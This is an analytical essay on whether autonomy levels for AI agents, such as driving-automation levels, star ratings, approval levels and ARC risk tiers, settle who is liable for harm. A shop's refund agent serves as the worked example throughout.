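When a clerk approves 18 wrong refunds out of 20, her role as approver doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The shop could blame the clerk, the manager who gave her 200 cases to approve, or the company that supplied the model. Responsibility frameworks try to decide this in advance, and they often borrow from the rules for cars.

### What the driving levels settle

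SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, describes six levels of driving automation that depend on two ideas. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking and watching the road but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature. Mercedes-Benz, for example, first offered its Drive Pilot for heavy traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h.

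| Level | Name | Who performs the driving task | Who acts if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person, with help with steering or speed | Person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Person, with help with both | Person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, within its design domain | Person, when the system asks |
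| 4 | High driving automation | System, within its design domain | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System |

The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can hold its lane and speed for an hour, but she has to watch the road the whole time. As Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3 she can look away until the car prompts her, and at Level 4 the car can pull over safely without her. The level doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so a Level 2 car could use a better model than a Level 4 shuttle that drives round one car park.

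SAE International assigns roles according to how a system is designed, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Likewise, the shop's clerk is still an approver when she clicks without reading. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but it doesn't show whether anyone performs them. The level also applies to the feature in use, not the whole vehicle, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 in a motorway jam. Build D, the shop's agent that works on a complaint until it closes the case, could similarly have one level for late parcels and another for damaged goods.

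J3016 imposes no requirements, so any duties have to come from the law. According to AI Laws' *Liability Perspective for Users of Autonomous Vehicles in the EU*, a Level 3 driver must take full control of the car after a warning and may be liable if she doesn't, while a Level 4 car has a technical supervisor who only has to evaluate alternative manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* reports that German and French law allows Level 4 operation, while Italy concentrates on controlled tests. It adds that liability rules still largely assume a human driver.

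Software agents have no settled equivalent of the design domain. Falconer points out in VentureBeat that the "road" for an agent may be the whole internet, where websites change overnight, and he recommends giving agents bounded problems. The shop could restrict build D to complaints about late parcels, for orders under £100 and less than 60 days old, and send everything else to a clerk. The code can check an order's price and age but can't reliably detect hidden instructions in a complaint, so the shop would still need a limit in the refund function. Build D can easily do the equivalent of pulling over by leaving the case open without paying, but an agent halfway through rewriting the order database may have no safe way to stop.

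### Liability that follows control

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to AI agents in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. They want to help courts apply tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation even without a contract. The brief is Falconer's example of a framework for answering "who is responsible?"

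In a negligence case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. Soder and colleagues think agents make each part harder to prove. Some harms are immaterial or show up only across many cases. Several companies may have contributed to the agent, which the researchers call the "many hands" problem, and the agent's route to its goal is hard to predict. If build D paid the wrong person, the shop might blame the model's developer, the developer might blame the shop's instructions, and both might blame a change to the courier's website.

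The brief proposes five levels, from simple to fully autonomous. Three considerations determine the level:

- how general the agent's functions are
- whether the user or the system decides when to act and how to complete the task
- how much access the agent has to outside tools and environments

Soder and colleagues based their table partly on Hugging Face's star scale, and added the agent's access to the world and the user's role. Their classification therefore combines control with reach and autonomy.

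Their main principle is that liability should move away from users as users lose control. They are inconsistent about where this shift begins, because their summary and main discussion treat Level 3 differently.

| Level | Liability in the summary | Liability in the main discussion | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Largely with the user | With the user | Unlikely to be appropriate |
| 3 | Begins to move to developers | With the user | Unlikely to be appropriate |
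| 4 | Begins to move to developers | Moves away from the user | Depends on the built-in checks |
| 5 | Developers and providers bear more | Moves away from the user | May be appropriate |

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if she took every reasonable precaution. The owner of a dog that bites someone may be liable in this way. The law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous activities. Soder and colleagues think a Level 5 agent might qualify because its access is very open-ended and people have few opportunities to oversee it. At Level 4, requiring approval for transactions or limiting the agent to a short list of websites might reduce the risk enough to avoid strict liability.

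"Developer" covers everyone who shapes the agent, including the company that trains the model and the company that writes the orchestration code. Soder and colleagues would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person needn't work out which of them made the mistake. This would help someone suing a chain of suppliers. It is less clear how it applies to a shop that writes its own orchestration code, since the shop is then both a developer and the user's employer.

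### What the British Acts contribute

The brief is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, passed in May 2024 but not yet fully in force, deals with criminal responsibility. If a driving offence occurs while a car is driving itself, the authorised company behind the system is responsible, rather than the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge"). The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure that passengers wear seat belts.

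Soder and colleagues describe both Acts as using levels of autonomy, but the scheme in their account seems simpler. Responsibility changes at a single threshold, when the vehicle is driving itself, and the rules then depend on whether a user-in-charge is present. This supports linking liability to control, but gives much less support to a five-step ladder.

Soder and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Cars pose an obvious danger to life and drive in a fairly bounded setting. At the time of the brief, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so nobody knew whether the liability rules worked. The 2024 Act also requires official authorisation before a vehicle can drive itself. Agents have no such scheme, so a buyer has to take more care in choosing one. They add that nobody has yet found a good way to measure the levels, and that stricter liability could deter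 smaller companies from developing new products.

Soder and colleagues also warn that users may deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expect to escape liability. For example, the shop could remove build D's approval gate and then claim it had no control over the refunds. They therefore want to leave neither side "fully off the hook", which means the decision to deploy an agent has to count as a form of control.

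The opposite incentive is just as troubling. If an approval step keeps liability with the user, a vendor has a reason to add one whether or not anyone can use it properly. A clerk with 200 refunds to approve would then be blamed for a system she can't really supervise. The brief partly addresses this by calling for developers to provide safeguards for when oversight falls short, and to draw on research into how people use computers. A court that took this seriously would have to consider the clerk's workload as well as the system's level.

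Besides tort, ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers giving companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits, and compensating victims without deciding who was at fault. A no-fault fund wouldn't need an autonomy level to decide who pays the victim, although it might use one to set each company's contribution.

### Levels of approval

Companies also have to decide internally who can authorise an agent. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposes six levels for this. He heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, and offers them as a basis for discussion. The levels depend mainly on what a person has to approve:

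- Level 0: the AI only informs, and people carry out every action.
- Level 1: a person approves each action before the AI carries it out.
- Level 2: a person approves a plan or a batch of actions.
- Level 3: the AI acts alone within set boundaries and refers anything else to a person.
- Level 4: people monitor the AI and step in if something looks wrong.
- Level 5: the AI sets its own goals.

With the same model and tools, build D could be at any level from 1 to 4 on Reavis's scale. The clerk might approve every refund, approve a list of 30 refunds for late parcels, let the agent pay up to £10 without asking, or only watch for unusual payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* could class the clerk as an approver in the first three cases, which Reavis's scale puts at separate levels. The level numbers are also easy to confuse, because an agent whose user approves only payments above a limit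 is at Level 4 on that paper's scale of user roles but at Level 3 on Reavis's.

Reavis would require more senior approval for higher levels. A business owner might be enough for Level 1, while Level 4 would need an executive's approval and perhaps a weekly review. He thinks Level 5 is unsuitable for companies today. He also insists that software has to enforce the boundaries. A policy that limits an agent to test systems does little if the agent's password also works on the live ones.

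He treats the level as only a partial measure of risk, since an agent that can make payments needs more controls than one whose actions are easy to reverse. He questions whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions. He also leaves open how an auditor could verify a claimed level. The scripted test described earlier would provide some of the evidence, at least for the approval gate.

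### From attributes to risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines many properties of an agent into a single result. The framework comes from the Responsible AI Institute and is meant for organisations that build their own agents. A rater selects one of the five user roles and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions. These include the agent's authority to act, the systems it can reach, whether anyone can reverse its actions, its memory, the sensitivity of its data, the routes by which data can leave, and its control over other agents.

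The result is one of three tiers:

1. Low, if every dimension scores 1.
2. Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. A consultant or approver role can also raise a borderline case to Medium.
3. High, if any dimension scores 3 or the user is only an observer.

ARC recommends controls for each tier, such as documentation and audit logs at Low, a kill switch at Medium, and outside validation and possibly board approval at High. It therefore sets out what an organisation should do before it deploys an agent, but not who pays if the agent causes harm.

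Averaging never changes the result, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate Low from Medium. An average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension to score 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes the agent Medium. Apart from the adjustment for the user's role, the highest score alone determines the tier. This simplifies the rater's job and fits the framework's best idea, that 11 harmless properties shouldn't cancel out one dangerous one.

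The drawback is that agents collect in the upper tiers. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rate, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low. Remembering the current session is enough for Medium. A 3 on any of the 12 dimensions is enough for High, so if each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be High (1 − 0.9¹²). Real scores aren't independent, but the calculation illustrates how quickly the chances add up. Liu and colleagues reply that early warnings will lead to better safeguards and more durable products. That may be so, but a company that finds nearly all its agents in the top tier will need another way to decide which to examine first.

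One of Liu and colleagues' examples also contradicts their scoring table. The table gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions and 1 for read-only or advisory access. Yet their typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 for authority and 1 for reversibility, and is rated Medium overall. The table is the better guide, and a shop that followed it would rate build D as High, whereas one that copied the example would rate it as Medium. This difference comes from the framework itself, not from the subjectivity in scoring that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

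### "Autonomy" in current law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't define them. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", where autonomy means some independence from human involvement. For systems it classes as high-risk, it calls for human oversight that suits the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. Officials can also consider autonomy when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. None of these provisions links a star rating, such as three stars, to a particular legal duty.

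According to Soder and colleagues, the Act classifies AI mainly by a model's capabilities and by use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement. They expect the rules on general-purpose models to cover agents at least in part, but consider the classification of agents unclear. Liu and colleagues say the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their spread. That seems too strong, since the Act's definition is broad enough to include agents, although it doesn't classify them separately.

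Official guidance for American banks doesn't fill the gap. Liu and colleagues report that two documents on managing model risk, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, exclude generative and agentic AI. Yet they also cite these documents as a reason to rate any customer-facing transaction agent as at least Medium.

No law or official guidance in force appears to assign duties by an agent's star rating or similar technical level. Vehicle rules come closest, but they assign duties according to who is driving and who must be ready to take over. SAE International lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term. Ordinary law still applies to agents, so a customer who is owed a refund can claim it from the shop whatever the star rating of the program that refused it.

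### One wrong refund, six designs

Builds C, D and E show how the frameworks differ on one task. Suppose the shop wrote the orchestration code itself and licensed the model from another company. In builds C and D, the approval gate makes the agent wait for the clerk before each payment. Build E can't pay anyone, so its gate makes the agent wait before running each script, and the clerk makes every payment herself.

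| Build | Gate | Stars | Reach | Clerk's role | Likely to answer for a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: one tool call | No | 2 | Can pay customers | Observer | The shop, for letting it pay unchecked |
| C: one tool call | Yes | 2 | Can pay customers | Approver | The shop, for its clerk's approval |
| D: loop of tool calls | No | 3 | Can pay customers | Observer | The shop, for letting it pay unchecked |
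| D: loop of tool calls | Yes | 3 | Can pay customers | Approver | The shop, for its clerk's approval |
| E: writes and runs code | No | 4 | Nothing outside its sandbox | Observes the analysis, then pays | The shop, for its clerk's payment |
| E: writes and runs code | Yes | 4 | Nothing outside its sandbox | Approves each script, then pays | The shop, for its clerk's payment |

The last column is an interpretation of general legal principles, and courts in different countries could disagree with it. The customer's contract is with the shop, so a customer who gets too little would normally claim from the shop. The shop would usually still be responsible if the clerk made the mistake, just as an electrician's employer is responsible for bad wiring. If the money went to a stranger, the shop would have lost its own money. To recover that money from the model's supplier, the shop would probably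 have to show a breach of contract, a lack of care or a defective product. That would be difficult if the shop had chosen to let the model make payments.

The shop appears in every row, even though the star rating ranges from two to four and the clerk's role changes. The gate affects what the shop did wrong and how many errors reach customers, but it doesn't change who is responsible to them.

The other ratings rank the designs in conflicting orders. Build E has the most stars but the least reach. Build D with a gate has one more star than build C without a gate, yet a person can stop each of build D's payments. On Reavis's scale, builds C and D are at Level 1 with the gate. Without it, they are roughly at Level 4 if somebody monitors the payments. Build E is at Level 0 for refunds, the lowest of the designs, because it only informs the clerk.

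ARC's scoring table puts builds C and D in the High tier with or without the gate, since a payment is hard to reverse. Build E's tier may depend on how the rater classifies the order file, which is unrelated to whether the agent writes code. The build could be Medium if customers' addresses count as confidential, but it is High if they count as regulated data.

Responsibility could shift if the shop bought build D as a finished product. Under Soder and colleagues' principle, a vendor that sold it without an approval step would bear more of the liability than one that supplied a usable one. If the shop switched off the approval step against the vendor's instructions, more of the liability should return to the shop. The star rating is the same in each case, so a court would need to know who supplied the approval step, who could change it, and whether the clerk could realistically use it.

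### Which rating to get first

A developer choosing a design needs the star rating first, because it determines what she has to build. She can assign it from a sketch and confirm it later from the code. Before connecting the agent to anything real, she should rate its reach, since removing a payment tool may improve safety more than lowering the rating by one star. She should then determine the user's role, which requires testing the approval gate and estimating how many requests each clerk can read. If the shop is buying the agent, the contract should also specify who may change these settings and who keeps the logs.

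An evaluator should usually begin with the agent's reach, because it determines what a failed test could damage. The agent's tools, passwords and permissions show whether she can test it safely on live systems. After that, the information she needs depends on the claim she is testing.

| Claim about an agent | Rating needed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "It plans its own steps" | Stars | The code in which the model's output controls a loop |
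| "It can't pay without permission" | Reach and user role | Account permissions, and scripted requests that try to pass the gate |
| "It resolves 90% of complaints correctly" | Performance | Results on complaints with known outcomes |
| "The customer controls it" | User role | Attempts to reject, edit and stop its work |
| "The customer is responsible for its actions" | Responsibility | The contract and the applicable law, along with the evidence on control |

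A rating can't substitute for evidence in another row. In particular, nobody can infer from an agent's stars who is responsible for what it does. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that developers must answer for agents with many stars because more stars mean more control for the model and less for the user, and liability follows control.

The argument's first step is wrong because much of the control that the model gains used to belong to the programmer, not the user. For example, when the shop replaces build C with build D, the clerk may have the same gate as before.

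The next step is also incomplete, because control over individual actions isn't the only kind that matters. A company that chooses an unsuitable agent or gives it an unlimited payment tool has exercised control before the agent acts. The reverse inference fails for the same reasons, so Build C's two stars are not evidence that a clerk was in charge of its refunds.

### When stars alone are enough

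There is still a good case for publishing only a capability rating. Someone who writes a reusable agent library can inspect its control flow, but she doesn't know which tools a buyer will add, who will supervise the agent or which country's law will apply. She can support a star rating, but if she also published a user role or named a responsible party, she would be guessing about other people's decisions.

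A technical rating is also harder to game with superficial changes. A vendor can add an approval button in an afternoon and call the product supervised, but to take a star off an agent that loops, it would have to remove the loop, which would change what the product can do. A cautious regulator might therefore assume that clerks will eventually approve actions without reading them, and judge the agent as if it had no approval step.

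Supporters of star ratings can also point to J3016, which describes driving features and leaves duties to legislators. They could argue that a technical scale is more useful if it stays out of disputes about blame. But J3016's levels describe the roles of the person and the system, so it is a precedent for descriptive scales in general, not for stars in particular. The regulator's argument is also incomplete, because a worst-case rating has to account for an agent's reach as well as its stars.

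The library author has the best case for using stars alone, because her product doesn't yet have a payment account, a clerk or a customer. Once a shop adds these, it also has to publish, or at least record, the other ratings, because it is the first party that can know them.
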